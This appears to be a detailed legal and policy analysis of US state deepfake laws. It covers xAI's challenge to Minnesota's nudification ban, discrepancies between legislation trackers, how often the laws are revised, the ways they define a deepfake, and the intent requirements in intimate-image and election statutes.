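On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted xAI the injunction that Frank had refused, blocking the law for the duration of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, describes a one-sentence order with no reasons. Courts usually weigh the chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges may doubt the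 law itself, or only Frank's view of the delay. xAI was in a much better position than Franson because it asked for an injunction before the law took effect, while she asked after the law she challenged was already in force.

xAI's original motion asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold. If the order follows that request, Ellison can still enforce the law against other services. An order against Ellison also probably would not stop a person depicted in an image from suing xAI. The appeal appears to be undecided as of December 2026.

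### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI concedes that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. It argues that HF 1606 goes far beyond that interest, and the U.S. Justice Department filed in its support in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

Ellison's office first answers that xAI has no speech at stake, because Grok is a tool and any speech belongs to its users. It adds that xAI cannot speak for those users, because the company forbids them to nudify real people and has begun suing those who do. This argument is good for users who make abusive images but weaker for a user who wants a satirical cartoon, because xAI would like to keep serving that customer. xAI also cites a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down Minnesota's tax on newspapers'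 paper and ink. The state replies that the newspaper was itself a speaker.

The state also argues that the law deserves a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because it regulates conduct, namely whether a tool has a certain feature. It compares the feature to a lock pick, whose sale expresses nothing. This is probably the state's weakest argument, because deciding whether a service has broken the law requires looking at what the picture shows, which is close to the definition of a content-based rule.

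If strict scrutiny applies, the breadth of the law becomes the main problem. Fortune (2026) reports xAI's complaint that "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. In its brief, the state accepts that the ban covers a clothed man whom software has put into a Speedo, and distinguishes him from a competitive swimmer photographed in one. The ban therefore protects a woman whom Grok users put into a bikini, while California's definition of nudity does not. But because the law has no exception for consent, it would also seem to cover a shop's virtual fitting room, where a customer uploads her own photograph to see herself in a swimsuit.

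The state answers the objection about consent by saying that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This is partly persuasive, because taking a picture is easy, but in making this argument the state also concedes that the law bans harmless pictures along with harmful ones.

xAI's complaint included satirical images of Donald Trump and of Musk himself in scant clothing. Borrowing the reasoning that had worked for its election law, the state answered that parody is exempt because no reasonable person would believe it. Yet its brief also says that a shirtless "strongman" version of a politician is acceptable so long as nobody uses an automatic tool to make it, and suggests Photoshop. If the exemption for unbelievable images covered that picture, the choice of tool would not matter.

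The most serious objection concerns liability without fault. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said a company could owe $500,000 even if it had tried to stop the use, which the guest called "basically strict liability". A company facing that risk will refuse many lawful requests to be safe. The state responds that xAI knows how to identify abuse and has failed to stop it. It cites xAI's own complaint, which says that in 2026 the company suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation. These figures prove that the problem is large, but they are also evidence that the company does some policing, which does not count in its favour under HF 1606. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is unsympathetic to Musk and to nudification apps, also criticised the law as not narrowly tailored.

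Minnesota has a stronger answer to the argument that other measures would be enough than California and Hawaii had when defending their election laws. xAI says that existing laws are enough, including the state's 2023 law and the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove reported images. The state points out that those laws work only after somebody has found the image, and that criminal penalties require a culprit the police can identify. The scale of the abuse while those laws were in force supports the state's argument.

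The state also has an advantage because xAI challenged the law on its face, so the test in *Moody v. NetChoice* applies. xAI gave examples of harmless pictures but did not count them, while the state could point to many images that the First Amendment does not protect. HF 1606 also avoids the 2002 Supreme Court decision on invented children because it requires an identifiable person. Ellison's position on the facial challenge is therefore stronger than the October order might suggest, though a court could still find that fear of the penalty suppresses too much lawful editing.

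Legislators could remove the two best objections with a short amendment. One clause would exempt images that the depicted adult had agreed to. The other would give companies with effective safeguards a defence like the one Texas's SB 441 gives AI developers. Minnesota would need to word its defence more strictly, because a defence that only required a policy would protect almost every company. xAI, for example, already has a policy against nudifying real people. The defence should instead depend on how often the safeguards fail.

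## How fast the laws were revised across the states

Minnesota amended its election law after one year, and Virginia amended its law on sexual images after five. Those intervals come from a handful of states. Legislators nationwide have passed well over 200 deepfake laws since 2019, and nearly all the election laws among them still have their original wording.

### The national counts

Ballotpedia has the most complete totals. Its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 174 state laws passed between 2019 and July 10, 2025, including 64 in 2025, compared with 52 by the same date in 2024. In Ballotpedia's newsletter, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026) reported 58 new laws in 2026 by late July, six fewer than at the same point in 2025. By late July 2026, 87% of all deepfake laws dated from 2024 or later.

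In July 2025, 82% of the 174 laws dated from 2024 or 2025, so about 31 were older. If those 31 are now 13% of the total, the states have passed roughly 240 laws.

Ohio is the only state without a deepfake law. Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) lists only Ohio and New Mexico as having no law on sexual deepfakes, and New Mexico has had a law on election deepfakes since March 2024. Of the 174 deepfake laws, 80 came from states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, 69 from states where Democrats did, and 25 from states with divided government.

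Kuckuk (2025) testified to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) in April 2025 and called it "fast" that 23 states had adopted election laws in a handful of years. That is fair, but it describes only how quickly states passed a first law.

### Why the trackers disagree

In mid-2026 some trackers counted 31 states with election deepfake laws and others 33, mostly because of two laws that are no longer in effect. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of election bills, last updated in June 2026, shows enacted laws in 33 states, including Massachusetts, where the law expired, and Hawaii, where a judge struck it down. Ryan also gives 33 and notes that those two laws are not in effect. Without them the count is 31, which matches the NCSL's June figure as reported in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). MultiState's *How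 States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also reports 31 but seems to include laws that courts have blocked, so its list of states may differ.

Trackers also differ on how many states ban some election deepfakes even when they carry a label. The NCSL counts three: Maryland, Minnesota and Texas. MultiState adds Oregon, though a memo from the Montana Legislature describes Oregon's law as a disclaimer rule. Ryan also counts four but includes California, whose ban a judge has struck down. In November 2024, the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted two bans among the first 20 states. Its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) counted three among the first 20, including California. California is hard to classify because a label protects anyone under its 2019 law but only some speakers under its 2024 law.

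A more basic problem is that trackers that search for particular words can miss laws worded differently. CAID, a group at the University of Denver, runs a tracker that includes a bill only if it matches a tag such as "synthetic media" and contains a core AI keyword. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* reports more than 400 bills since 2019 but none in Indiana, Maine or Michigan, although all three states have enacted election deepfake laws. Such a search could also miss the sentence Virginia added to its law in 2019, which covers "creating, adapting, or modifying" an image and never mentions AI.

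These gaps can distort trends. Among states with calendar-year sessions, CAID found one bill in 2022, 59 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 125 in 2025. The dip in 2024 is hard to believe, since Ballotpedia counted 52 laws enacted across all states by July of that year. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) covers 319 bills from 2019 to 2024 and reports a surge in 2024. CAID's estimate that about 8% of regulatory bills became law is also doubtful, because its classifier picked up only about 23 enactments.

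Lists compiled bill by bill have errors too. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of intimate image bills has two entries for Florida's HB 757, both marked as enacted. It marks Georgia's SB 466 as failed, while WashU Law lists it as in force from July 2024. But it also shows that the Texas governor vetoed H.B. 449, which explains why the code lists only SB 441 as the source of the 2025 changes to the sexual deepfake offence. 404 Media was probably wrong in August 2025 to call Michigan the 48th state with a deepfake law, because Michigan had already enacted one on elections in November 2023.

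### Separating first laws from revisions

None of these totals separates a state's first law from a change to an existing one, but Ballotpedia's 2025 figures allow a rough division. Between January and July 10 of that year, states enacted eight laws on political deepfakes, while the number of states with such a law rose by seven, from 21 to 28. The difference is due to Rhode Island, which passed two bills in the same month, according to Public Citizen's list. So none of the eight appears to have been a revision.

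States enacted 42 laws on sexual deepfakes in the same period. The number of states with such a law rose by 13, from 32 to 45, so at most 29 of the 42 could be revisions. The actual number is probably much lower, because legislators often pass companion bills or deal with adults and children separately. Michigan's governor, for example, signed two companion bills on the same day that August.

Since 2019, only California, Minnesota and New York have revisited an election law, according to Public Citizen's election list. Arizona and New Hampshire each enacted two laws, but so close together that they look like companion laws rather than revisions.

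### Sixteen laws and eight revisions

The table covers the main laws from earlier sections and adds election laws from New York, Washington, Florida and Louisiana. Intervals start in the month of enactment. If legislators have not revised a law, its interval ends in December 2026 or when the law expires. Illinois is missing because Public Citizen lists three enacted laws on sexual deepfakes there without dates. Illinois legislators added a deepfake provision to an elections bill in May 2026, but Public Citizen had not listed that bill as enacted by mid-June.

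| Law | Enacted | Revised | Months to revision | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sexual images | Mar 2019 | Apr 2024 | 61 | Wider; longer time to prosecute |
| Texas, elections | Jun 2019 | No | 90 so far | |
| California, right to sue over sexual images | Oct 2019 | Oct 2025 | 72 | Wider; adds services and suppliers |
| California, elections | Oct 2019 | Sep 2022 | 35 | Later expiry date only |
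| | | Sep 2024 | 24 | Wider in almost every part |
| Minnesota, elections | May 2023 | May 2024 | 12 | Narrower offence; harsher for candidates |
| Washington, elections | May 2023 | No | 43 so far | |
| Texas, sexual images of adults | Mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | 24 | Wider; adds still images and threats |
| Texas, child abuse imagery | Mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | 24 | Wider; adds obscene AI images and cartoons |
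| New York, elections | Apr 2024 | Jun 2024 | 2 | Follow-up law |
| Florida, elections | Apr 2024 | No | 32 so far | |
| Alabama, child abuse imagery | Apr 2024 | No | 32 so far | |
| Hawaii, elections | Jul 2024 | No | 29 so far | |
| Massachusetts, elections | Nov 2024 | No | Expired after 3 | |
| Montana, elections | May 2025 | No | 19 so far | |
| Minnesota, nudification services | May 2026 | No | 7 so far | |
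| Louisiana, elections | Jun 2026 | No | 6 so far | |

Louisiana's legislature passed two election bills in May 2024, but the governor vetoed both the next month, and the state did not enact its first law for another two years.

A statute-year is one law on the books for one year. The sixteen laws have been on the books for a combined 685 months, or 57 statute-years, and legislators revised them eight times. That is 0.14 amendments per statute-year, or about one for every seven years a law has existed.

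Two of the eight revisions are marginal. California's 2022 amendment changed only the expiry date, and Public Citizen lists New York's second law without describing it, so that law may have added to the first instead of repairing it. Without those two, the rate falls to one revision every nine or ten years. Chance also matters with only eight events, and a standard 95% range runs from about one revision every four years to one every sixteen.

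The sixteen laws are also not a random sample. They are among the best documented, partly because legislators or judges returned to them. Several California laws from 2024 are missing, and including them would lower the revision rate if legislators have left them unchanged. Public Citizen's dates allow a fairer test for election laws, using all 33 states. Counting from each state's first election law to June 2026, or to the law's expiry in Massachusetts, gives about 63 statute-years. There were four revisions in that time, or about one every sixteen statute-years. Public Citizen may have missed small amendments in larger bills, though it did catch one in Minnesota.

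### Why the average interval misleads

The simplest measure of speed is the average of the eight completed intervals in the table, which is 32 months. This average makes revision look faster than it has been because it excludes laws that legislators have not yet revised. Texas's election law has gone 90 months without a change but is not counted, while New York's two-month interval lowers the average.

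The bias is worse when most laws are young. Suppose ten states passed laws in January 2024, one amended its law after a year, and the other nine will amend theirs after ten. In December 2026 the average completed interval would be one year. The true average, 9.1 years, could not be calculated until 2034.

A better method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes unrevised laws for as long as they have been observed. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age at which legislators first revised a law, we take the laws that had reached that age unrevised and calculate the fraction that remained unrevised after it. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age gives the estimated share of laws still unrevised at that age.

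| Age of law | Laws that reached this age unrevised | First revisions at this age | Share still unrevised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 1 year | 12 | 1 | 86% |
| 2 years | 10 | 2 | 69% |
| 2 years 11 months | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 5 years 1 month | 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 years | 2 | 1 | 18% |

For example, eight of the ten remaining laws passed the two-year mark without a revision, so the share still unrevised falls from 86% to 69% (86% × 0.8). The young laws from Massachusetts, Montana and Louisiana, and Minnesota's ban on nudification services, count only in the early rows because they are not yet two years old.

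The share of laws not yet revised falls below half at just over five years. Among laws that have been revised, the median time to revision is two years, so leaving out the unrevised laws makes revision look more than twice as fast as it is. The last two rows depend entirely on three laws from 2019 and could easily change.

### Revisions and advances in the technology

The technology changed too quickly for legislators to wait five years to revise their deepfake laws, and parts of several laws became outdated.

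| Advance | Date | When a law caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped videos on Reddit | 2017 | Virginia's sentence on altered images, March 2019 | About 2 years |
| DeepNude, which undressed photographs | 2019 | Texas made owners of such apps liable, mid-2025 | About 6 years |
| Stable Diffusion, realistic stills from typed text | August 2022 | Texas and California extended their sexual deepfake laws to stills, 2025 | About 3 years |
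| ElevenLabs' public voice-cloning tool | January 2023 | Texas's election law still covers only video | Nearly 4 years so far |
| OpenAI's preview of Sora, realistic video from typed text | February 2024 | California dropped its election law's comparison with an original recording, September 2024 | 7 months |

The quickest response in the table is also the one that a federal judge found unconstitutional a year later.

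Some of these lags were the drafters' fault. Texas legislators, for example, limited their sexual deepfake offence to video about ten months after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out. Other laws needed no change because they already covered more media. Minnesota's 2023 definition included images and sound, and California's election law had covered audio since 2019. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that a law tied to a particular technology ages badly. In these cases, the words that aged worst described a medium, such as "video", rather than an AI method.

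The rate of revision rose once the tools reached ordinary users. Up to the end of 2022, the four laws from 2019 had one revision, the change to California's expiry date, in about 14 statute-years. From January 2023, the sixteen laws had seven revisions in about 43 statute-years, roughly twice the rate. Legislators made no substantive change to any of the sixteen between March 2019 and March 2024, although image generators went from a specialist's tool to a free download in that time.

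### What came first in January 2024

Accounts of why states acted often cite the January 2024 robocalls in New Hampshire that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice, and the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread later that month. If these incidents prompted the laws, the bills should have been introduced after them.

Many state bills on election deepfakes came before the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. Minnesota and Washington enacted laws in May 2023, and Michigan followed in November. MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws* counted seven states with new bills that year, including Minnesota and Washington. Public Citizen's list includes 2023 bills in Illinois, New York, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Ohio. None became law under its original number, but Wisconsin enacted its bill's companion in March 2024. *State Regulations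 of AI in Elections*, published by the law firm McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff in spring 2024, mentions the Biden calls and names ten states that had acted, five of them before the calls.

The calls may still have helped bills to pass. Three states enacted their first election deepfake law in 2023 and sixteen did in 2024, including six that March. But 2024 was also a presidential election year, and legislators would have worried about deepfakes even without the calls. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee published an advertisement made entirely with AI images. New Hampshire, where voters received the calls, did not enact its first such law until July 2024. The calls seem to have added urgency to bills that legislators were already considering, but it is hard to separate their effect from the election's.

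The influence of the Swift images is harder to test because Public Citizen's list of intimate image laws gives no dates. Pluribus News' *Deepfake legislation gains momentum as lawmakers seek to curb AI misuse* traces the rise in deepfake laws to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and says the images amplified the issue. Virginia's 2024 revision is consistent with that account. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the sponsor filed the bill on January 9, before the images spread, but committees rewrote it twice in February, so the images could have affected the final text.

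Local victims may have mattered as much as celebrities. Former television meteorologist Bree Smith told Tennessee legislators that scammers had used semi-nude deepfakes of her to seek money from her fans. Connecticut Senator Heather Somers backed a bill after someone circulated suggestive AI images of her, and New Jersey's governor signed that state's law beside a high school student who became an activist after being targeted.

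The revisions had more ordinary causes, such as an expiry date in California, an approaching election in Minnesota and a city attorney's lawsuit in San Francisco. The Kohls video came closest to being a trigger, but at least one bill in the package Newsom signed afterwards was already pending.

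## How definitions and intent requirements changed

Most revisions that did more than change a date altered what a deepfake law covers or what state of mind it requires. Legislators nearly always widened the coverage as image generators and voice cloning improved. In laws on sexual images, they have also been dropping the requirement that the offender intend to harm the victim, and courts have mostly upheld intimate image laws without that requirement. Federal judges blocked election laws in California and Hawaii that did not require a harmful purpose.

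### Three kinds of definition

Some definitions depend on how the item was made. Utah's election law, as quoted by Larkin, covers audio or visual content "substantially produced by generative artificial intelligence". Others depend on the result. Minnesota's election law covers a recording "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. A third kind, which includes Virginia's 2019 provision on altered images, covers an image if people can recognise a real individual who did not agree to it.

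Election deepfake laws usually define a deepfake by both how it was made and whether people would believe it. Of the eighteen laws Larkin compared in January 2025, fifteen mentioned a tool or method and thirteen required that a reasonable person would believe the fake. Larkin's lists show about twelve laws that did both. Five states, including Washington, named generative adversarial networks in their laws without defining the term.

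Laws on sexual images depend more on the person depicted, because the wrong lies in using somebody's body or likeness without permission. That is why Florida, unlike Louisiana, does not accept a label as a defence for a sexual deepfake. But Florida's definition also depends on how the image looks, since it must show a "realistic version of an identifiable person". A clumsy composite of a recognisable person could therefore violate Virginia's law but not Florida's.

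### Four fakes under each definition

The differences are easiest to see with examples. Suppose one person swaps a woman's face onto another body in a video. A second types her name into a generator and gets a picture of her without supplying a photograph. A third clones her voice for a phone message. A fourth makes a small edit to a real photograph, like the pronoun pins in the Montana mailers.

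| Fake | Technique (Utah, elections) | Result (Minnesota, elections) | Person (Florida, sexual images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Covered if AI did most of the work | Covered if convincing | Covered if realistic, sexual and recognisable |
| Likeness generated from a name | Covered | Covered if convincing | Probably covered, though nobody altered a picture of her |
| Cloned voice | Covered | Covered if convincing | Not covered, because the law is limited to pictures |
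| Lightly edited photograph | Probably not covered | Covered if it shows speech or conduct that never happened | Covered only if the edit makes it nude or sexual |

A law that defines deepfakes by the technique used to make them can be hard to enforce, because prosecutors have to prove which technique was used. Mai and colleagues point out that people who share AI images rarely disclose how they made them. Some developers put hidden watermarks in their models' output, but research is mixed on whether the watermarks survive when somebody retrains the model. Such a law also misses the same deception when it is made another way. Powers Gardner and Cleland give the example of a robocall with the wrong election date, which misleads voters equally well in a cloned voice or a hired actor's. They add that a broad definition of AI may cover too much, including ordinary photo editing.

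The result test covers all four fakes unless the legislature has limited which media the law applies to. In January 2025 the election laws of Wisconsin and Idaho covered audio and video but not still images, so neither covered a generated photograph of a candidate taking a bribe. The person test covers crude fakes as well as good ones, but it needs another condition, such as nudity, or it would ban people from posting holiday photos of their friends.

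### Which words needed rewriting

Terms that named a medium failed first, such as "video" in Texas and "audiovisual work" in California. Terms that presuppose an original caused trouble next. California's 2019 election law compared a fake with the genuine recording, and legislators dropped that comparison in 2024. Delaware's election law still contains one, but it causes no problem because it is only an alternative to a plain result test. Florida's law may still have a problem. The original version, in Florida Senate's *Promotion of an altered sexual depiction; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2022), defines the image as the result of a "modification, alteration, or adaptation", so someone who typed a name into a generator could argue that they modified nothing. The current version, in Florida Senate's *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2026),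 adds the verb "generate", which includes "create", but leaves the older definition unchanged. A court would probably read the two definitions together and reject the argument.

Some laws name techniques that are now dated, but this has not yet caused trouble in court. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under any of the election laws during the 2024 campaign, so no judge had to decide whether a law that mentions generative adversarial networks covers a newer kind of model. Public Citizen's list of election bills shows no later fix to this wording in any of the five states.

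Result tests have needed little rewriting because more fakes meet them as tools improve. In 2025, Texas replaced the intent-to-deceive requirement for sexual deepfakes with a result test. But these tests depend on the audience. People who have seen hundreds of fakes may doubt any surprising clip, and a defendant could then argue that a reasonable person would no longer believe one.

The wording about the depicted person has changed least. Virginia's 2024 revision left its sentence on this unchanged, and Florida has kept its definition of an identifiable person word for word since 2022, although it amended the same section in 2025 and 2026.

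### When a generated person is identifiable

A prosecution can fail even when the photographs are real if the person in them cannot be identified. Justia's *People v. Devine* summarises a 2023 Illinois case in which a man used a woman's phone to text intimate pictures of her to himself. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he had disseminated them, but that she was not identifiable because they were close-ups without any distinctive feature. The red nail polish she had worn that day and the pictures' presence on her phone were not enough to identify her. The court left his conviction reduced to disorderly conduct.

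There may be no fact of the matter about who is in a generated image. Mai and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. A face swap always contains a real person's likeness, but a face generated from a general description may resemble somebody in the training data closely, slightly or not at all. Official guidance does not specify how close the resemblance must be, which features count, or whether software has to reach the same answer as a human investigator.

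Measuring resemblance does not settle whether a generated image depicts a real person. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six systems trained on synthetic faces. In every dataset, the researchers could match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. When people checked the matches, some contained no visible face, and reviewers disagreed about whether the two faces in others were alike. Forensic examiners also use tattoos, skin marks and hand vein patterns, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested these on generated images.

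Careful drafting can avoid much of the difficulty of deciding whether an image depicts a real person. Virginia requires that the maker meant to depict an actual person, which protects someone who creates an image of an invented woman that happens to resemble a real one. Florida's law has no such clause, so that defendant would have to rely on the word "willfully". Identification can also be disputed when somebody posts a headless nude with a woman's name and workplace. Minnesota's law on genuine intimate images lets prosecutors identify the victim from personal information displayed with the picture. Florida's law mentions only her face, likeness and other recognisable features, so a defendant there could argue that the body might be anyone's.

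### Laws about users and laws about tools

Defining a deepfake does not determine who is responsible for it. Ding and colleagues read 63 enacted laws on sexual deepfakes from 44 states, as they stood in May 2026, and sorted them by the technology they regulate. Only five (7.9%) explicitly covered companies that provide technology. The rest addressed individuals who make, request or share the images.

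Two of the five laws, from California and New York, concern websites where images circulate. The other three, from Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas, concern the tools that make them. Tennessee's law covers tools "designed for" making the prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of a generator that somebody "used to create" a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. An undressing app that nobody has used yet could therefore fall under Tennessee's wording but not Arkansas's.

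The count is probably too low. It leaves out California's AB 621, which covers nudification services and their suppliers, and Florida's rule that platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours. Adding both would raise the share to about one law in nine. Minnesota's 2026 ban on services that make nude images came too late to be counted. Even so, legislators mostly left the user as the only person liable while they updated their descriptions of the image.

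### From intent to harass to lack of consent

Legislators first focused on the motive of the person sharing an image. By 2019, 43 states and the District of Columbia had laws on sharing intimate images. In *People v. Austin*, decided that year, the Illinois Supreme Court named 27 states that required a malicious purpose, such as an intent to harass or humiliate, and four that did not (Illinois, Wisconsin, New Jersey and Delaware). The court listed Minnesota among the 27 by mistake. Minnesota's basic offence required no bad motive, and an intent to harass only raised it to a felony. Delaware's law worked in a similar way, but the court put it in the other group.

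According to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), legislators are mostly amending existing laws on intimate images to cover AI. When they add a definition to an old offence, its intent requirement also applies to deepfakes, as happened in Virginia. Legislators who write a new offence can decide what intent to require. Texas legislators wrote one in 2023 and did not require an intent to harm.

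Florida shows both habits in one section of its code.

| Conduct, without the person's consent | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake | Not covered | Felony if done "willfully" |
| Asking for one | Not covered | Felony if the person knew or should have known it was a fake |
| Sharing one | Felony if done "willfully and maliciously" | Unchanged |
| Possessing one in order to share it | Not covered | Felony if the person intends to share it maliciously |

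The combination is odd because a man who makes a fake of his neighbour commits a felony even if he never shows it to anyone, while a friend who finds it and posts it to amuse a group chat can argue that he meant no malice. Florida legislators seem to have known how to avoid this, because a 2025 bill on images of identifiable minors would have punished anyone who "willfully and intentionally" shared them, according to a Florida Senate staff analysis.

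Legislators have followed this trend mainly by adding offences that depend on consent, and less by removing motive requirements from existing ones. Virginia, for example, still requires an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate.

### The argument over intent to harm

The best test of leaving out a motive requirement came from Minnesota, in a case about real images. Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's television login to get into her other accounts, where he found a photograph and a video of her having sex with another man. When he threatened to release them, she told him that doing so was a crime. He then sent the video to 44 people and posted it online. The trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison.

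Casillas meant to harass her, and prosecutors had charged him on that basis. But a defendant in a free speech case may argue that a law is invalid because of its effect on other people, and in 2019 the Minnesota Court of Appeals accepted that argument. The court held the law overbroad because it did not require intent to harm and because it punished people who merely should have known that consent was missing.

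Booksellers, publishers and press photographers supported that view when the state appealed. In their brief, summarised in Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas*, they objected to criminalising publishers for negligent mistakes about consent, and noted that the great majority of states required an intent to harm. Their worry is serious, because a photo editor handles pictures of strangers every day and cannot interview each of them. But a motive requirement also protects people who share images thoughtlessly. The state's highest court, which eventually upheld the law, gave the example of a husband who ignores his wife's wishes and shares a picture of her breastfeeding.

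One argument against requiring malice is that, as the Illinois court reasoned in *Austin*, a woman suffers the same loss of privacy whatever the sender's objective was. After the defendant's relationship with a man ended, he told their families that it was her fault. She responded with a letter giving her own account, and attached sexual images of another woman along with that woman's text messages to him. She said that she was defending herself. A jury might well have believed her, and a law that required malice would then have given the woman in the pictures no protection.

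A motive requirement fits deepfakes even less well. Someone who makes fake nudes for his own pleasure usually hopes the woman will never find out, so he can hardly intend to harass her.

For sexual images, the argument against requiring malice is stronger, but the photographers' complaint about negligence deserves an answer. The law could require that the person knew consent was missing or consciously disregarded the risk, as the Texas court interpreted its state's law to require in *Ex parte Jones*. That would make little difference to people who create fakes, since they know that nobody agreed. It would protect someone who forwards a realistic clip honestly believing it is commercial pornography.

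### Why courts upheld the laws on real images

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and upheld the law. The state had asked the justices to treat serious invasions of privacy as a new category of speech outside the First Amendment. They declined because the U.S. Supreme Court requires evidence of a long tradition before recognising a new category. They also rejected the argument that the law covered only obscenity, child pornography and speech that is part of a crime. Many nude pictures fall outside these categories, including one that a man sends a woman after a date and asks her to keep to herself.

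The law therefore had to survive on its merits, and the court applied strict scrutiny. It found a compelling interest in the evidence of harm. Victims suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, employers who search for their names find the pictures, and some victims kill themselves. The court then found the law narrowly tailored for several reasons:

- Legislators had defined the images closely, and the person in them had to be identifiable.
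- The defendant knew, or should have known, that the person in the image reasonably expected privacy when somebody obtained or created it.
- The defendant had to share the image intentionally and without her consent.
- Seven exemptions protected journalism, medicine, science, commercial work and other legitimate uses.
- The images concerned private matters, which receive less protection than public debate.

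The justices said that a person who wants to share such a picture can "[s]imply ask permission", and they could not imagine an emergency that would make this impossible. They also rejected the suggestion that Minnesota should have relied on civil lawsuits, partly because a lawsuit may expose the victim's name.

The Illinois court had reached the same result under an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The law need not be the least restrictive option. The court chose this test because the Illinois law regulated purely private matters and depended on how somebody had obtained and published an image, so the same picture was lawful if its subject agreed. Justice Garman dissented, arguing that officials had to look at a picture's content to apply the law, since sharing an unflattering picture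 of a clothed man was no crime but sharing a picture of him naked might be. Her objection seems right, and *Casillas* is the safer precedent because the law there survived the harder test.

### Whether the reasoning covers invented images

Both courts ruled on pictures of the victims' own bodies. The obvious objection to extending their reasoning to deepfakes is that a deepfake reveals no private fact about the victim, because the body shown belongs to another woman or to nobody. *Austin* makes this objection look strong, because the court compared the law with rules on medical records and Social Security numbers, and relied on the old right to sue over the disclosure of private facts.

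The reply starts from the same opinion, in which the court described privacy law as covering four distinct wrongs. Disclosure of private facts is only one. Two others are putting a person in a false light and appropriating her name or likeness, and a sexual deepfake can do both. The compelling interest in *Casillas* was the health and safety of the state's citizens, and the secrecy of the information mattered less. The court quoted an earlier Minnesota decision that a naked body is "known to others only by choice". A convincing fake also takes that choice away, because people who see it believe they have seen her naked.

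Victims describe the same injuries. Megan Hurley, who testified for Minnesota's nudification ban, told legislators that she had never taken or exchanged nude pictures. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, she still missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and find the other women in the images. Jessica Guistolise expected to have to tell future employers about the images because she did not know where they were.

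The interest behind the older laws carries over well to deepfakes, but the tailoring carries over less well. As with *Ex parte Jones* in Texas, the difficulty is that deepfake laws have to leave out the expectation of privacy, one of the limits that saved the older laws. In Illinois, that element confined the offence to the kind of dealings people have in a close relationship. Without it, the first of the court's two reasons for the easier test is much weaker. The second reason still applies to a fake of a classmate but is doubtful for a fake of a senator, because the Illinois court stressed that the U.S. Supreme Court had never struck down a privacy law protecting someone who was not a public figure. Deepfake laws protect celebrities and politicians as well.

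Florida's law exempts online services that carry other people's content, the police, people who report crimes and people taking part in legal proceedings. Unlike the Minnesota law in *Casillas*, it has no exemption for journalism, art or matters of public interest. Under its plain wording, an artist who makes a realistic nude montage of a president commits a felony, even if he labels it and never displays it. The ban on making images also has less support in the precedents than the ban on sharing them, since nearly all the harms that the two courts listed came from exposure. The state could fairly answer that a victim who learns of a private collection cannot know whether it will stay private, but neither court had to consider that argument.

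Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that AI-made sexual images remain protected speech under current doctrine because none of the recognised exceptions comfortably fits them. This is probably correct, but a state can still restrict protected speech if it justifies the law. The Minnesota court found that many genuine photographs were also protected but upheld the law. States should usually be able to justify laws against sharing a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable private person without consent.

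### Intent in election laws

Election deepfake laws cannot rely on consent as intimate-image laws do, because a satirist cannot sensibly ask a senator for permission, so they rely much more on intent to separate fraud from ordinary political speech. These laws have two state-of-mind requirements, one about whether the item is fake and the other about its effect on voters, and legislators have revised them separately.

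| Election law | Knowledge that it is fake | Purpose regarding voters or candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Made with intent to deceive | To injure a candidate or influence the result |
| California, 2019 | Knowledge or recklessness | To injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Should have known | To injure a candidate or influence the result |
| Minnesota, 2024 | Knowledge or recklessness | Unchanged |
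| California, 2024 | Knowledge or recklessness | None; harm had to be reasonably likely |
| Hawaii, 2024 | Recklessness | None; recklessness about the risk of harm or changed votes was enough |
| Montana, 2025 | Should have known | None for the distributor; the fake itself must be meant to injure or deceive |
| Utah, 2026 draft | Knowledge or recklessness | None for the distributor; the fake itself must be meant to injure or influence |

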